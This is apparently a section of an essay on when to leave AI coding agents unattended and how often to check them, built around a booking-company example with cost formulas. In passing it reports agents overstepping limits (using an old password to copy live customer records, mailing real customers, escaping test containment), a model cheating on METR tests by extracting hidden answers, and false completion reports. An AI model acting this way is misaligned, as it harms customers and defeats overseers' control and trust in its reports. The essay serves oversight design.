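Suppose the agent reports that it has upgraded every library and that all tests pass. The engineer reads the changes and makes a trial booking on the test server, which succeeds. The engineer then tests a refund and finds that the balance is wrong. The engineer corrects the code, and no customer is affected.

So far the engineer has looked only at the code. During the night the agent may also have done things that left no trace in it:

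| What happened overnight | Does the finished code show it? | Where the engineer could find it |
|---|---|---|
| Refunds stopped reducing the balance | Yes, to someone who tests a refund or reads that part closely | A test with a charge and an equal refund |
| Two rented machines are still running | No | The cloud account's activity log |
| The tests sent booking confirmations to real customers, whose addresses were in the test copy | No | The mail server's log |
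| The agent found an old password and copied customer records from the live system | No | The live database's access log |

The agent's own log would help with some of these, but it may record only that the agent ran a script, not everything the script did. The cloud provider, the mail server and the database can keep records that don't depend on the agent's account, but these are good evidence only if the agent has no permission to change or delete them. The records may also be missing, because many databases don't record who has read what unless someone turns that on beforehand, and few of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey kept records of their agents' actions.

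Nobody will read eight hours of logs before the first customers arrive, but the engineer can search them for money spent, messages sent outside the company, passwords used, and data read or changed outside the project, which might take ten minutes. The engineer could then shut down the machines, delete the copied records and change the password. But the customers would already have the false confirmations, and the company could only write to them again and apologise.

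## Which work can be left unattended

The booking company's agent made both mistakes in the same unattended run. At eight in the morning, the engineer could correct the refund code but could not unsend the confirmations that had gone to real customers. So the choice is often which actions within a run the agent may take alone and which should wait for a person.

### How much freedom agents should have

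*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) argues that nobody should build agents that can write and run their own code "beyond predefined constraints". It ranks systems by how much of the program the model controls. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At successively higher levels, the model chooses between paths, picks tools, decides whether to continue, and finally writes and runs new code. At the lower levels, developers decide what code the agent can use, so they can block contact with outsiders, for example, but an agent that writes its own code can cause a breach they didn't foresee.

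Mitchell and colleagues review the benefits and risks of giving AI agents more control, but present no measurements. They find that risks to safety, privacy and security grow as people give up control, though agents also become more useful. As a warning, they cite a false alarm in 1980, when computers reported over 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America and people discovered the error by comparing separate warning systems. Supporters of full autonomy argue that such systems could help offset human error or solve problems such as hunger and climate change. Mitchell and colleagues answer that people should keep some control over even the most capable systems.

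How much this rules out depends on how "fully autonomous" is defined. The paper's table of levels counts any agent that writes and runs new code, which would include the booking company's agent and most coding agents. The words "beyond predefined constraints" exclude an agent confined to a test server. That narrower definition is easier to defend, but it doesn't settle how closely anyone must watch an agent that does have limits. The missile alarm doesn't settle that either, because people there had independent evidence to compare before anyone did something irreversible, while someone clicking through approval prompts usually lacks both the evidence and the time.

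Anthropic has nearly the opposite concern, that people give agents less freedom than the agents can handle. Its study of agent autonomy calls this a "deployment overhang". Claude Code's longest turns grew gradually and did not jump when new models came out, which Anthropic takes as a sign that existing models could already do more alone. It also compares those turns, which lasted well under an hour, with METR's estimate of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, but warns that the two figures measure different things.

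Anthropic sells the product, but the larger problem is that the argument covers only what agents can finish, while a delegator also has to consider what happens when they fail. Someone may be right to keep even a capable agent away from the company's bank account.

Much recent guidance for companies takes a middle position, in which people approve important actions at first and relax that requirement as the agent proves reliable. Under this approach, people still approve actions that are risky, sensitive or hard to reverse.

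This is sensible, but a convincing record takes longer to build than most people would guess. Suppose a delegator rules out any error rate that would produce an unbroken run of successes less than 5% of the time. Twenty clean runs then rule out only error rates above about 14%, and it takes 149 to rule out rates above 2%. Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment resolved 39% of silent defects. If reviewers notice the same share of serious errors, 149 apparently clean runs rule out only rates above about 5%. The record also becomes less relevant when the model or the kind of task changes.

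### When attending a run pays

Someone has to pay for attention, usually in working hours. Let a be the cost of attending a run, q the probability that the run contains a serious error, d the probability that oversight catches the error in time, and L the loss if it does not. An unattended run has an expected loss of q × L. An attended one costs a + q × (1 − d) × L. Attending is therefore cheaper when:

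a < q × d × L

Suppose having the engineer stay for two hours costs $150, one run in fifty contains a serious error, and d is 13.6%, the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers blocked. If the error would cost $5,000, attending saves $13.60 on average, far less than the $150 it costs. If the error would cost $500,000, attending saves $1,360 on average and is well worth it. Attending breaks even when the error would cost about $55,000.

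The $150 and the 2% are invented for illustration, and the 13.6% comes from testers with nothing at stake. Replacing the 13.6% with the 59.6% that Yan's participants achieved when they approved every action lowers the balance to about $12,600. A delegator who has no estimate of q can still use the formula to see which input matters most.

The value of d also depends on the type of error. For a deletion as fast as the one at PocketOS, d is roughly zero for someone reading the log, so watching is worth nothing against that error, however large the loss.

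The formula treats a 2% chance of losing $500,000 as equal to a certain loss of $10,000. That is reasonable for a large firm with hundreds of runs a week. A small company that would go bankrupt after one such loss should be willing to pay more than $10,000 to avoid the risk.

### Removing the dangerous permission

Attending is often the wrong remedy even when the formula favours it. Suppose the $500,000 loss could happen only because the agent can write to the live booking system. The engineer could withhold that access and make the live changes in the morning, at a cost of, say, $50 in working time. Suppose too that a serious error on the test server would then cost $1,000 in repairs, with the same 2% probability. The expected costs are:

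| | If the error could cost $5,000 | If the error could cost $500,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the run alone | $100 | $10,000 |
| Attend the run | $236 | $8,790 |
| Remove the permission | $70 | $70 |

Watching the agent leaves most of the risk in place, because people miss most errors. Removing the permission eliminates the large loss whether or not anyone is watching. In the second column, removing the permission would still be the cheapest choice if the morning's work cost $8,000.

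Withholding a permission works only if the agent can do most of its job without it. An upgrade agent rarely needs the live system, but an agent that answers suppliers has to get its replies to them. Splitting the job may help. The agent can write the replies overnight and a person can send them in the morning, though this delays them by a few hours. If the replies are urgent, the company has to choose between supervising the agent and accepting the risk of letting it send them unsupervised.

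### Which mistakes can be undone

An action is reversible if someone who notices it can fully undo its effects with an acceptable amount of time and money. Creating a file is usually reversible, because someone can delete it. But if another program reads the file at midnight and emails its contents to customers, deleting the file in the morning does not undo the emails.

Anthropic uses an email to a customer as its example of an irreversible action. A second email can correct a wrong price, though the customer may already have cancelled, but it can't undo the leak of a medical record. The harm from a bad email depends on what is in it, so a single rule for all email will be too strict for a meeting reminder or too lax for a contract.

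PocketOS had backups, but a backup makes deletion reversible only if the same mistake cannot destroy both the data and the backup. Before leaving, the engineer can check whether the agent's access key could delete the backup. If it could, the deletion counts as irreversible for this run.

A reversible error can also become irreversible over time. Suppose the company keeps each daily backup for 14 days, and an upgrade starts saving some customers' bookings under the wrong date. On the first morning, the engineer can restore the previous night's copy and lose almost nothing. On the tenth day, restoring the last good copy would erase ten days of new bookings, so someone has to find and correct the errors by hand. By the fifteenth day, every remaining backup contains wrong dates. An action is therefore safe to leave unattended only if someone is likely to notice an error before the repair becomes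 impossible or too expensive.

In a sample of almost a million agent actions on Anthropic's public API, Claude judged that 0.8% appeared irreversible. If each action had an independent 0.8% chance of being irreversible, a run of 100 actions would have a 55% chance of including at least one. The real share of such runs is probably lower, because irreversible actions are likely to cluster in agents that send messages or make payments. Most irreversible actions will also be correct. But Claude judged each action in isolation, so it could not count errors that became irreversible because nobody noticed them.

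### Stakes, checking, instructions and other people

The stakes of an action depend on where it happens. Deleting a database is routine on a test server and ruinous on a live system. This makes general risk ratings a poor guide. Claude rated actions in Anthropic's sample from 1 to 10 for risk, and gave trading cryptocurrency for profit an average of only 2.2, below retrieving patients' medical records at 4.4. For an agent trading with somebody's savings, 2.2 would be far too low. (Anthropic could not tell whether the trades were real.)

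Low-stakes decisions can also add up. In Baum and colleagues' example, the agent that handles a research leader's correspondence also declines meetings for her. Each refusal has a good reason, such as an earlier commitment, but over a week most of them go to students seeking supervision, who tend to ask at short notice. Someone approving the refusals one at a time would probably agree with all of them, and only a review of the whole week would show that the students are going without supervision.

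Work that is easy to check is easier to leave unattended, because the morning review is more likely to find any errors. Market research is harder to check than the payment code, which can be tested against known refund totals. A price change is even harder to check, because its effect on sales may take months to show.

Agents also seem weaker at work that is hard to check. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newer models had improved on the design task, from clearly below METR's standard a year earlier to borderline above it. In November, Hong (2026) reported trying six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI in *How good are Fable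 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* None met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two that lead its index of AI capabilities. If agents make more errors on work where reviewers catch fewer of them, delegators have two reasons to be cautious about leaving that work unattended.

An instruction can be clear to the person who wrote it and still leave out information the agent needs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares its test conditions to those of a new hire or freelancer with little background knowledge. This suggests checking whether a competent freelancer who had never seen the company could do the job from the written instruction alone. If not, the agent is likely to guess at something. Yang and colleagues' agents stopped overstepping once their instructions specified what they could touch.

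A clear instruction can also be wrong. An agent told to "remove every library the program no longer uses" may delete one that a separate program needs for the annual accounts. The agent will have followed the instruction perfectly, but nobody will discover the problem until the accountant next runs that program.

The last criterion is who bears the loss. The formula for attending adds everyone's losses together, but the company saves the $150 while its customers may suffer most of the harm. A company can reasonably risk its own cloud budget, but its customers agreed to book through its website, and few would think this included letting an agent work on their records unattended. Other people who could be harmed have not agreed to anything. Mitchell and colleagues give the example of an agent with access to someone's phone conversations that posts intimate details about the people on the other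 end.

Before leaving an agent unattended on work that affects outsiders, a delegator can ask whether those people would notice a mistake and know whom to tell. The students in Baum and colleagues' example may never learn that an agent turned them down. Banning every unattended action that affects outsiders would be too strict, since even a meeting reminder affects them.

### What capability tests leave out

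A more capable agent will usually make fewer mistakes. The best known measure of capability is METR's time horizon, the length of task that an agent completes about half the time, but it doesn't measure how much harm the agent does when it fails. An agent that gives up on the payment library does little harm, while one that finishes the job but deletes the payment records along the way does much more. METR's tests don't distinguish these failures in the way a delegator needs, and nothing in a test environment belongs to a real customer.

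A delegator would much rather know how long a task the agent can do with 99% reliability. METR does not publish that figure, because measuring it would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty ones could distort the result. A rough calculation shows how much shorter the 99% horizon could be. METR's analysis fits a curve in which success falls as tasks get longer, roughly of this form:

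p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the task's length, h is the 50% horizon, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If a model has a 50% horizon of 40 hours and an 80% horizon of 8 hours, then b is about 0.86 and the 99% horizon is about 12 minutes.

Those 12 minutes are a poor basis for planning. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty hardly changes as tasks lengthen from 2 to 30 minutes, but rises steadily with length outside that range. The curve therefore doesn't describe short tasks well. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is also a much smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

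Estimates of long horizons are also uncertain. Only five of the 228 tasks took people 16 hours or more, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, and METR describes measurements above 16 hours on that set as unreliable. Cotra puts the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% range of 5.3 to 66. METR's November update added much longer tasks, but in its title Kinniment and colleagues still describe the relevant capabilities as "getting harder to measure". *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that if the human times were consistently too long or too short by as much as people usually differ, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3. It also found that the rate of improvement was much more stable, changing by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

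Cheating adds to the uncertainty. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the model sometimes extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR estimated a horizon of about 71 hours when it excluded the runs with cheating, a shorter one when it counted them as failures, and a longer one when it counted them as successes. It considers none of the three estimates robust.

The horizon is an average that can hide a great deal of variation. GPT-5 has a horizon of a little over two hours. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Rerunning the agent on a task it always fails gains nothing, but a delegator could, with more confidence than a 50% horizon suggests, leave it alone on a task it reliably completes. A delegator can't tell from the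 horizon which group a task belongs to, but the company's own record with that kind of task might show it.

People sometimes make the opposite mistake and multiply small failures into a large one. If an agent gets each step right 95% of the time, the chance of getting twenty steps right is:

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

This holds only if errors are independent and the agent never corrects them, and neither is true of most real runs. Errors tend to cluster because one misunderstanding can spoil many steps. In the extreme case, the agent understands the job in 95% of its runs and gets every step right, and misunderstands it in the other 5% and gets every step wrong. Each step is still right 95% of the time, and now the whole run is too. Bad runs are rare in this case, but each is much worse, since the engineer finds twenty faulty upgrades instead of one.

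Agents also correct many of their mistakes. If tests expose 80% of the errors and the agent fixes them correctly, each step ends up wrong 1% of the time, and the chance that all twenty are right rises to 82%. This calculation is more relevant to code than to correspondence, because an agent can't take back an email it has sent.

### Limits that hold when nobody is watching

While the engineer sleeps, the only human oversight left is whatever someone set up before leaving. Baum and colleagues call this anticipatory oversight, and say that the delegator's instructions for it should cover four things. For the booking company, they might look like this:

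- **Purpose:** upgrade the libraries, but treat working refunds as more important than finishing the list.
- **Boundaries:** use only the test server and the passwords provided.
- **Considerations for cases the rules don't settle:** protect customers' privacy, and prefer a change that is easy to undo.
- **Reasons to stop and ask:** leave a library after three failed repairs, and leave any change to the way refunds work.

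Writing this down has no effect unless something makes the agent comply. Baum and colleagues list three means: training the model to respond to such reasons, building restrictions into the agent's program, and placing restrictions outside it. The outside restrictions matter most at night because they still work if the agent loses or misreads its instructions, as Summer Yue's agent did.

*Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) proposes a way to build such restrictions. The developer writes a specification listing the agents, tools and data in a system, what each may do, and where a person must give permission. Separate software checks the agents' interactions against the specification and keeps a record, so the system does not depend on any agent's self-restraint. Luo and Leon-Garcia built a prototype of some of the main parts, which shows that the idea can work but not how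 much harm it would prevent.

The booking company can do much of this with ordinary tools. The test server should hold made-up customer addresses and have outgoing email switched off, which would have prevented the false confirmations. The agent's key should open only that server and expire at 6 a.m. A spending limit in the cloud account caps the bill. A small program can count failed repairs and move the agent on after the third.

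Mitchell and colleagues warn that an agent that writes its own code can keep creating processes outside the limits that people set. The escape of OpenAI's test agents was an extreme case, but it shows that a single barrier is not enough when the possible loss is large. Keeping the live password where the agent's server cannot reach it is safer still.

Limits can also create an illusion of control. A company may write careful rules, collect logs that nobody reads, and believe that it is supervising its agents. Baum and colleagues call this oversight theatre and say that it does not count as oversight. Excluding such cases defends their theory, but it doesn't help a company find out whether its own limits work. The company can find out by testing them directly. For example, before going home, the engineer can try to open the live database with the agent's key and check that the attempt fails.

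Baum and colleagues accept that no set of instructions is complete, since the same fact can be a reason for an action in one case and against it in another. The delegator can revise the instructions after each run, but only after a mistake has shown the need. This works well when early mistakes do little harm, but it would be a poor way to learn about payments to real customers. Baum and colleagues also recognise that some systems will not be ready, citing a live trial in which Shapira and colleagues catalogued eleven kinds of failure, including destructive actions and false reports of completion. Baum and colleagues say a company should postpone a high-risk deployment if the conditions for proper oversight cannot be met.

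### Sorting the booking company's work

The engineer can now divide up the evening's work:

| Part of the work | Decision | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Upgrading minor libraries on the test server | Leave unattended | The project's history can restore every file, and no customer is affected |
| Upgrading the payment library there | Leave unattended, then test refunds before release | Errors may be hard to see, but they do no harm until release |
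| Renting machines for tests | Leave unattended with a fixed cap | The money is gone once spent, but the cap makes the loss small |
| Testing booking confirmations | Leave unattended with outgoing email switched off | A sent email is irreversible and reaches people outside the company |
| Deleting old files and databases | List them overnight and delete them in the morning | The agent may not know who still uses them |
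| Changing the live system | Keep for a person during working hours | The loss could be large, and customers would bear much of it |

The agent can work on the payment library all night, even though it is the riskiest code in the project, because no change takes effect before the morning review. If the company released new versions automatically at midnight, the same work would belong in the last row.

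It is harder to decide whether the agent that writes to suppliers can be left unattended, because most of the evidence about leaving agents alone comes from software. It could draft replies overnight for someone to send in the morning. After a few hundred drafts that nobody had to correct, the company might let it acknowledge deliveries by itself. A person should still send orders for new stock, because they commit the company to paying for it.

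## How often to check on a long run

Some tasks run too long for anyone to watch throughout but are too risky to leave unchecked until they end. Suppose the booking company gives an agent two days to clean up its customer records. A mistake on the first morning could spread through thousands of records by the second evening, so the engineer can plan check-ins during the run. More frequent checks take more working time, while longer gaps give an unnoticed error more time to do damage. The best interval minimizes the combined loss from checking time and damage.

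### The cheapest interval

Let each check cost c. The agent makes λ serious errors an hour, and each error costs k for every hour it goes unnoticed. The engineer checks every T hours, and we assume for now that each check finds every serious error made so far.

The checks cost c/T an hour. An error can happen at any point between two checks, so on average it lasts half the interval and costs kT/2. With λ errors an hour, the expected loss is λkT/2 an hour:

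cost per hour = c/T + λkT/2

Longer intervals make the first term smaller and the second larger. The total is lowest where its derivative, −c/T² + λk/2, is zero, which gives:

T = √(2c/(λk))

Suppose a check costs $20, which is 16 minutes of an engineer's time at $75 an hour, perhaps five for looking and eleven for leaving other work and getting back into it. Suppose too that the agent makes a serious error every 20 hours on average, so λ is 0.05. If an unnoticed error costs $10 an hour, the best interval between checks is about 8.9 hours, and the engineer can leave the agent alone all night. If it costs $1,000 an hour, the best interval is about 54 minutes.

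Rough estimates of the inputs are good enough. Checking twice as often as the best interval, or half as often, raises the total cost by only 25%. Because of the square root, an estimate of λ has to be wrong by a factor of four to make the interval wrong by a factor of two.

At the best interval, the checks cost the same as the errors noticed late. *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (2013) gives the same balance for errors in large computer systems. A delegator can use this rule without knowing λ. If check-ins cost $500 last month and errors noticed late cost $50, the check-ins were probably too frequent, unless many errors are still undiscovered.

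Engineers worked on this problem long before AI agents existed. Kaio and Osaki (1988), in *Inspection policies*, compare several schedules for machines whose failures show only when someone inspects them, starting from a well-known model by Barlow and others. The same square root appears in computing, where Saxena, Hukerikar and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function*, rederive a 1974 rule for how often a long computation should save its work. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) reaches a similar formula for how often to retest an agent whose behaviour drifts. It also proves that evaluation has no value if its results cannot affect repairs. A check-in likewise has no value if the engineer cannot stop or correct the run.

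The failure rate, λ, is the hardest input to estimate. Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) suggests one rough method. If an agent is equally likely to fail at every moment of a task, METR's 50% time horizon is its half-life, and its failure rate is 0.69 divided by that horizon. A 40-hour horizon gives about 0.017 failures per hour of human work. An agent that does five hours of human work in one hour would then have about 0.09 failures per hour of elapsed time.

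But a failed task does not always do serious harm, and the failure rate may change during a run. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, quotes Ord's later view that the rate falls as a task goes on, but shows that horizon curves cannot establish this. A mixture of hard and easy tasks can produce the same curve whether the risk within each task falls, stays constant or rises. The company's own count of serious errors per hour of agent work is a better guide, even if it is rough.

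### When checks miss errors

Suppose each check finds a given error with probability p. The first check after the error comes T/2 later on average. If that check misses it, the error lasts at least another T. Finding it takes 1/p checks on average, so the mean detection delay is:

T/2 + T(1/p − 1) = T(1/p − 1/2)

The best interval becomes:

T = √(c/(λk(1/p − 1/2)))

With p = 1 this is the earlier formula, and Kaio and Osaki's result for fallible inspections reduces to it when an inspection takes no time. At p = 0.39, the share of silent defects that people resolved in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, the interval is about half as long, so 8.9 hours becomes 4.4 and 54 minutes becomes 26. Even with twice as many checks, an error lasts about twice as long as it would with perfect checks, and the total cost doubles.

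The formula assumes that every check has the same chance of finding an error, even if earlier checks missed it. But an engineer who overlooks a wrong refund at nine o'clock will probably look in the same places at eleven and overlook it again. In the extreme case, every check reveals the same 39% of errors and no check reveals the rest. The average detection rate is unchanged, but the best interval at $10 an hour becomes about 14 hours, longer than with perfect checks, because checking more often helps with only 39% of the errors.

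A low detection rate can be a reason to check more often or less often, depending on why people miss things. Dissanayake and colleagues' data suggest something in between, since defects that were hard for one person to spot tended to be hard for the next. Changing what each check covers should help more than repeating the same check. The engineer could test a refund at one check-in and read the mail server's log at the next.

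People may also check less carefully when they check often, as seems to have happened with Anthropic's testers late in a session. If the engineer's detection rate fell in the same way, the formula would give a shorter interval between checks. At $1,000 an hour, the best interval is 26 minutes when p is 0.39, 18 minutes when it is 0.2, and under nine minutes when it is 0.05, which is less than the 16 minutes each check takes.

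Longer checks can lower the total cost. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a paper on how much time AI saves, uses a rule from search theory in which the chance of missing something falls exponentially with the time spent looking. Under this rule, if five minutes of looking finds 39% of errors, ten minutes finds 63%. The extra five minutes raise the cost of a check only from $20 to about $26, because the engineer still has to leave other work just once. At a loss of $10 an hour, a ten-minute check every seven hours costs about $7.60 an hour in total, compared with $9.10 for a five-minute check every 4.4 hours. The rule assumes that the searcher might look anywhere, so it doesn't help with an error in a log that the engineer never opens.

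### Losses that no interval can reduce

If an error does damage L₀ at once, the hourly cost gains a term λL₀. This term doesn't depend on T, so changing the interval between checks doesn't affect it. Preventing a deletion like the one at PocketOS requires either checking the action before it runs or denying the agent permission to take it.

Other losses can be reversed only for a limited time, such as the 14 days before the last good backup expires. If each check has a 39% chance of detecting the problem, one check in that time leaves a 61% chance of missing it. Six checks reduce that chance to about 5%, if they are independent.

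The engineer can also lower k by having the agent work on a copy of the records, which a person merges into the live system later. Each hour an error goes unnoticed might then cost $10 instead of $1,000. Over eight hours, the combined expected cost of checks and errors would fall from about $360 to $36, assuming perfect checks in both cases.

This matters most at night, when using the copy lets the engineer sleep and a check that wakes them costs far more than $20. If the engineer puts that cost at $200, the formula gives a check every 2.8 hours at $1,000 an hour and every 28 hours at $10 an hour.

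### Errors that come in clusters

The formulas so far use a constant λ, but an agent that has just made a mistake may be more likely to make another. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a recorded coding session. About five minutes in, the agent tried to read a script from the wrong location, although an earlier search had shown the right one. Three minutes later it reported that a setup step was missing, after it had already inspected the file containing that step. Such a false belief can stay in the agent's working text and mislead it again.

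They describe this with a Hawkes process, a model in which each event temporarily raises the rate of further events. Seismologists use the same kind of model for aftershocks. In its simplest form:

λ(t) = μ + Σ a × e^(−β(t − tᵢ))

Here μ is the error rate when nothing has gone wrong recently. The sum runs over all past errors, at times tᵢ. Each raises the rate by a, and the increase fades at a speed set by β. Yan and colleagues track two kinds of error, false beliefs and invalid actions, and let each raise the rate of the other.

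Suppose μ is 0.05 an hour, and each error adds 0.15, fading by half every three hours. Right after an error the rate is 0.20, four times its usual level. The best interval depends on the square root of the rate, so it halves, from 54 minutes to 27 in the $1,000 case. After three quiet hours it is back up to about 34 minutes. (This treats the rate as steady between checks, which is only roughly right.)

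The evidence comes from two sets of records. In the first, Yan and colleagues fitted the model to coding sessions from five software projects and tested it on 78 other sessions from the same projects. Those 78 sessions contained 52 incidents. On average, the timing of each incident was about 21% more likely under the model with a memory of past errors than under a model without one. The second set covers 9,017 decisions by agents on a benchmark of multi-step tasks, with 270 failures. Memory also improved these predictions, by about 15% per failure.

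These gains are modest and rest on little data. Of the 78 sessions, 49 had no incidents and only eight had more than one, so few sessions could show clustering. Yan and colleagues call the analysis exploratory and its labels provisional. They had already tried other specifications, and the gain in predicting timing on an earlier test set of 26 sessions was too small to distinguish from chance.

Errors could also cluster because some tasks are harder than others, without one error causing the next. A recent error is a reason to check the run either way, but the engineer's response should depend on the cause. If a false belief is causing the errors, correcting it or restarting the agent with clean notes may end them. If the task is too hard for the agent, the errors will return after a restart, and a person should take over.

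Yan and colleagues then simulated a project in which control could pass back and forth between a person and an agent. They trained a policy to decide who should be in charge and how hard the person should check, using a score that combined the project's quality with penalties for labour, risk and handovers. When the agent started in charge, the policy scored −93.6, compared with −98.1 for leaving the agent in charge throughout. When the person started, it scored −94.7, compared with −96.0 for keeping the person in charge throughout. A version of the policy with no memory of when errors happened scored −97.2 when the person started, which was worse than never handing over.

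In the simulation, the share of time under human control depended so heavily on the assumptions that a company could not adopt any of the percentages. When the agent started in charge, the share rose from 1% to 74% as the tendency of errors to cause more errors tripled. The share fell from 76% to 14% when the fixed cost of human control rose from 25% below the baseline to 25% above it.

It also assumes that checking makes one error less likely to lead to another, and that the supervisor learns of each incident promptly. The second assumption is the bigger problem for an unattended run. An undetected defect never enters the history, so an agent that gets everything wrong unnoticed looks as safe as one that gets everything right. Yan and colleagues leave detection delays to future work and describe limited permissions and separate environments as the first line of defence.

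In *Cadence*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) used real agent runs to test a schedule that reacts to recent history, though a second AI model did the checking instead of a person. The monitor first checked after five steps. After each satisfactory check, it waited two steps longer before the next one, up to 20 steps. If it found serious trouble, it made the agent redo the step and went back to checking every five steps.

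With the reactive schedule, an agent solved 42.3% of 300 software problems and received 5.9 checks per problem. When the same monitor checked every five steps, the agent solved 42.0% but received 8.0 checks per problem, so the reactive schedule used about a quarter fewer checks without lowering the success rate. When the monitor checked every seven steps, the agent received 5.1 checks per problem and solved 33.3%.

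The monitor also gave advice at every check and ran on a stronger model than the agent, which solved only 17% of the problems alone. With a better agent, the gain from monitoring fell from 25 percentage points to about 5. A person cannot check every five steps, but can follow the same pattern by waiting longer after each check that finds no problem and returning to short intervals after one that does.

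### Time, milestones, spending and events

A clock is only one way to trigger a check-in:

| Trigger | Example from the record clean-up | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| **Time** | Every four hours | Anything that does its damage within four hours |
| **Milestone** | After the first 50 records | An agent that gets stuck before the milestone |
| **Spending** | After every $20 of computing | Errors that cost nothing extra to make |
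| **Event** | After the third failed attempt at the same record | Errors that give no sign |

Milestones suit work in which later steps build on earlier ones. In the experiment that Salerno and colleagues mention, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025, *When Should Users Check?*) had 48 participants supervise simulated agents that filled a shopping cart, edited images or played a cooking game. It is one of the few results from outside software. In some trials, participants checked during the task at points calculated to minimise the total time, and in others they checked only at the end.

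Checks during the task cut the average time from 265 seconds to 229, or 13.5%, and 81% of participants preferred them. They saved about 29% of the time when the agent's error came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late. Each trial took only about four minutes, and six of every seven contained an error, so the percentages may not hold for a two-day run. The results still support checking near the start, where a misunderstanding would spoil the most work.

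An agent that has misread its instructions is wrong from the first minute, so the engineer should look at the first 50 cleaned records before the agent goes on to the next 5,000. In one of Kaio and Osaki's inspection models, the first inspection should come after a longer wait than the later ones, but that is because the machine starts in working order.

The only guidance on other details of milestones is practitioners' advice. Osmani recommends writing testable conditions for "done" before the run, so that the agent cannot quietly redefine them, and having the agent save its progress after each meaningful unit of work.

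The evidence for spending triggers also comes from incidents and practitioners' warnings. Their advantage is that checks become more frequent when spending speeds up. If a check happens every $20 and the agent starts spending five times as fast, the checks come five times as often. Like a spending alert, the trigger should count machines rented or requests sent rather than wait for the bill.

Event triggers put the Hawkes idea into practice, but many failures don't set one off. When Wang and colleagues tested a monitor that reacted only to fixed patterns, such as repeated actions, it never intervened on 35 of the 152 problems that the agent failed. In those runs the agent had typically changed the wrong code, used faulty logic or fixed only part of the problem. People can also ignore events that reach them. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of more than 100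 developers in which 94% missed sabotage that a coding agent had inserted. Even with explicit warnings from a monitor, 56% accepted the malicious code.

Combining triggers covers some of these gaps. For the record clean-up, the engineer could check after the first 50 records, then every four hours, and sooner if the agent spends $20 or fails three times on one record.

### What to look at in five minutes

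Nobody can read the whole log of a long run in a five-minute check-in. Long and colleagues cite an average reading speed of 238 words a minute, or about 1,200 words in that time. They also cite Anthropic's figure of roughly 3,200 words of output from Claude for a single user request.

No experiment seems to have tested what a short check-in should cover, but the failures described in earlier sections suggest an order for the checks. The engineer can first compare what the agent is doing now with the written conditions for "done", to see whether it has strayed from the task or got stuck. The engineer can then check the independent records used in the morning review, such as the list of rented machines and the mail server's log.

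The engineer can spend the remaining two or three minutes testing one requirement on finished work, before reading the agent's summary. In the record clean-up, the engineer might pick a few customers at random and compare their old and new entries. Choosing different customers and a different field each time makes the checks more independent. Before leaving, the engineer should note any recent errors and schedule the next check-in sooner if there were several.

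### Dividing attention among several agents

Research on robots offers a rough limit on how many agents one person can supervise. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) describes work by Olson and Wood, who estimated the best number of robots per person by dividing the time a robot can work alone by the time each interaction takes. In their simulated search task, the benefit of adding robots levelled off at about eight.

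The best check-in interval can be used as the time an agent can be left alone. If that interval is 54 minutes and each check takes 16, one engineer can supervise at most about three agents. If the engineer's checks catch only 39% of errors, the interval falls to 26 minutes and the limit to one or two agents. Even at the 54-minute interval, three agents would be a strain, because checking them would take 48 of every 54 minutes, and if two needed help at once, one would have to wait while its losses grew.

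When there isn't time for every check, the riskiest agent should get the most checks, but its share of them should be smaller than its share of the risk. The total loss is lowest when the number of checks for each agent is proportional to √(λk). Suppose three agents make errors equally often, and an unnoticed error costs $160 an hour for the one cleaning the records, $40 for the one answering suppliers and $10 for the one redesigning invoices. The square roots of these costs are in the ratio 4 to 2 to 1, so if the engineer has time for seven checks a day, the agents should get four, two and one respectively.

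People who run several coding agents at once do not seem to check them on a schedule. Long and colleagues interviewed 14 experienced users at Microsoft Research, eight of whom usually had three sessions going. They kept track with terminal windows, notes and home-made dashboards, but missed agents that had stalled or were waiting for an answer. Many had started the extra sessions to fill time while waiting for the first.

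Long and colleagues then built a tool that helps users plan the work, records what each agent does and shows which ones need attention. In an experiment with 16 developers on short coding tasks, the tool raised the rate of finished tasks by 63%, and participants supervised one more agent at their busiest. They did not report feeling significantly more in control of the agents or more successful at redirecting them.

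A dashboard can show the engineer that the supplier agent has been waiting for an answer since ten o'clock. But the engineer still has to open some of the agent's last 30 emails to check whether they quoted the right prices, and an extra agent leaves less time for that.

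## Who is responsible when nobody was watching

Check-ins help only if somebody makes them. Suppose the booking company runs its two-day clean-up of customer records over a weekend, when nobody is at work. On Monday morning the engineer finds that the agent kept renting machines it didn't need, and the company owes $9,000. The agent has also merged two customers who share a name and deleted one of their bookings as a duplicate. The customer whose booking was deleted finds out when she arrives and someone else has her place.

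People who ask who is responsible for the harm may want to know what caused it, who is to blame, who has to answer for it or who has to pay.

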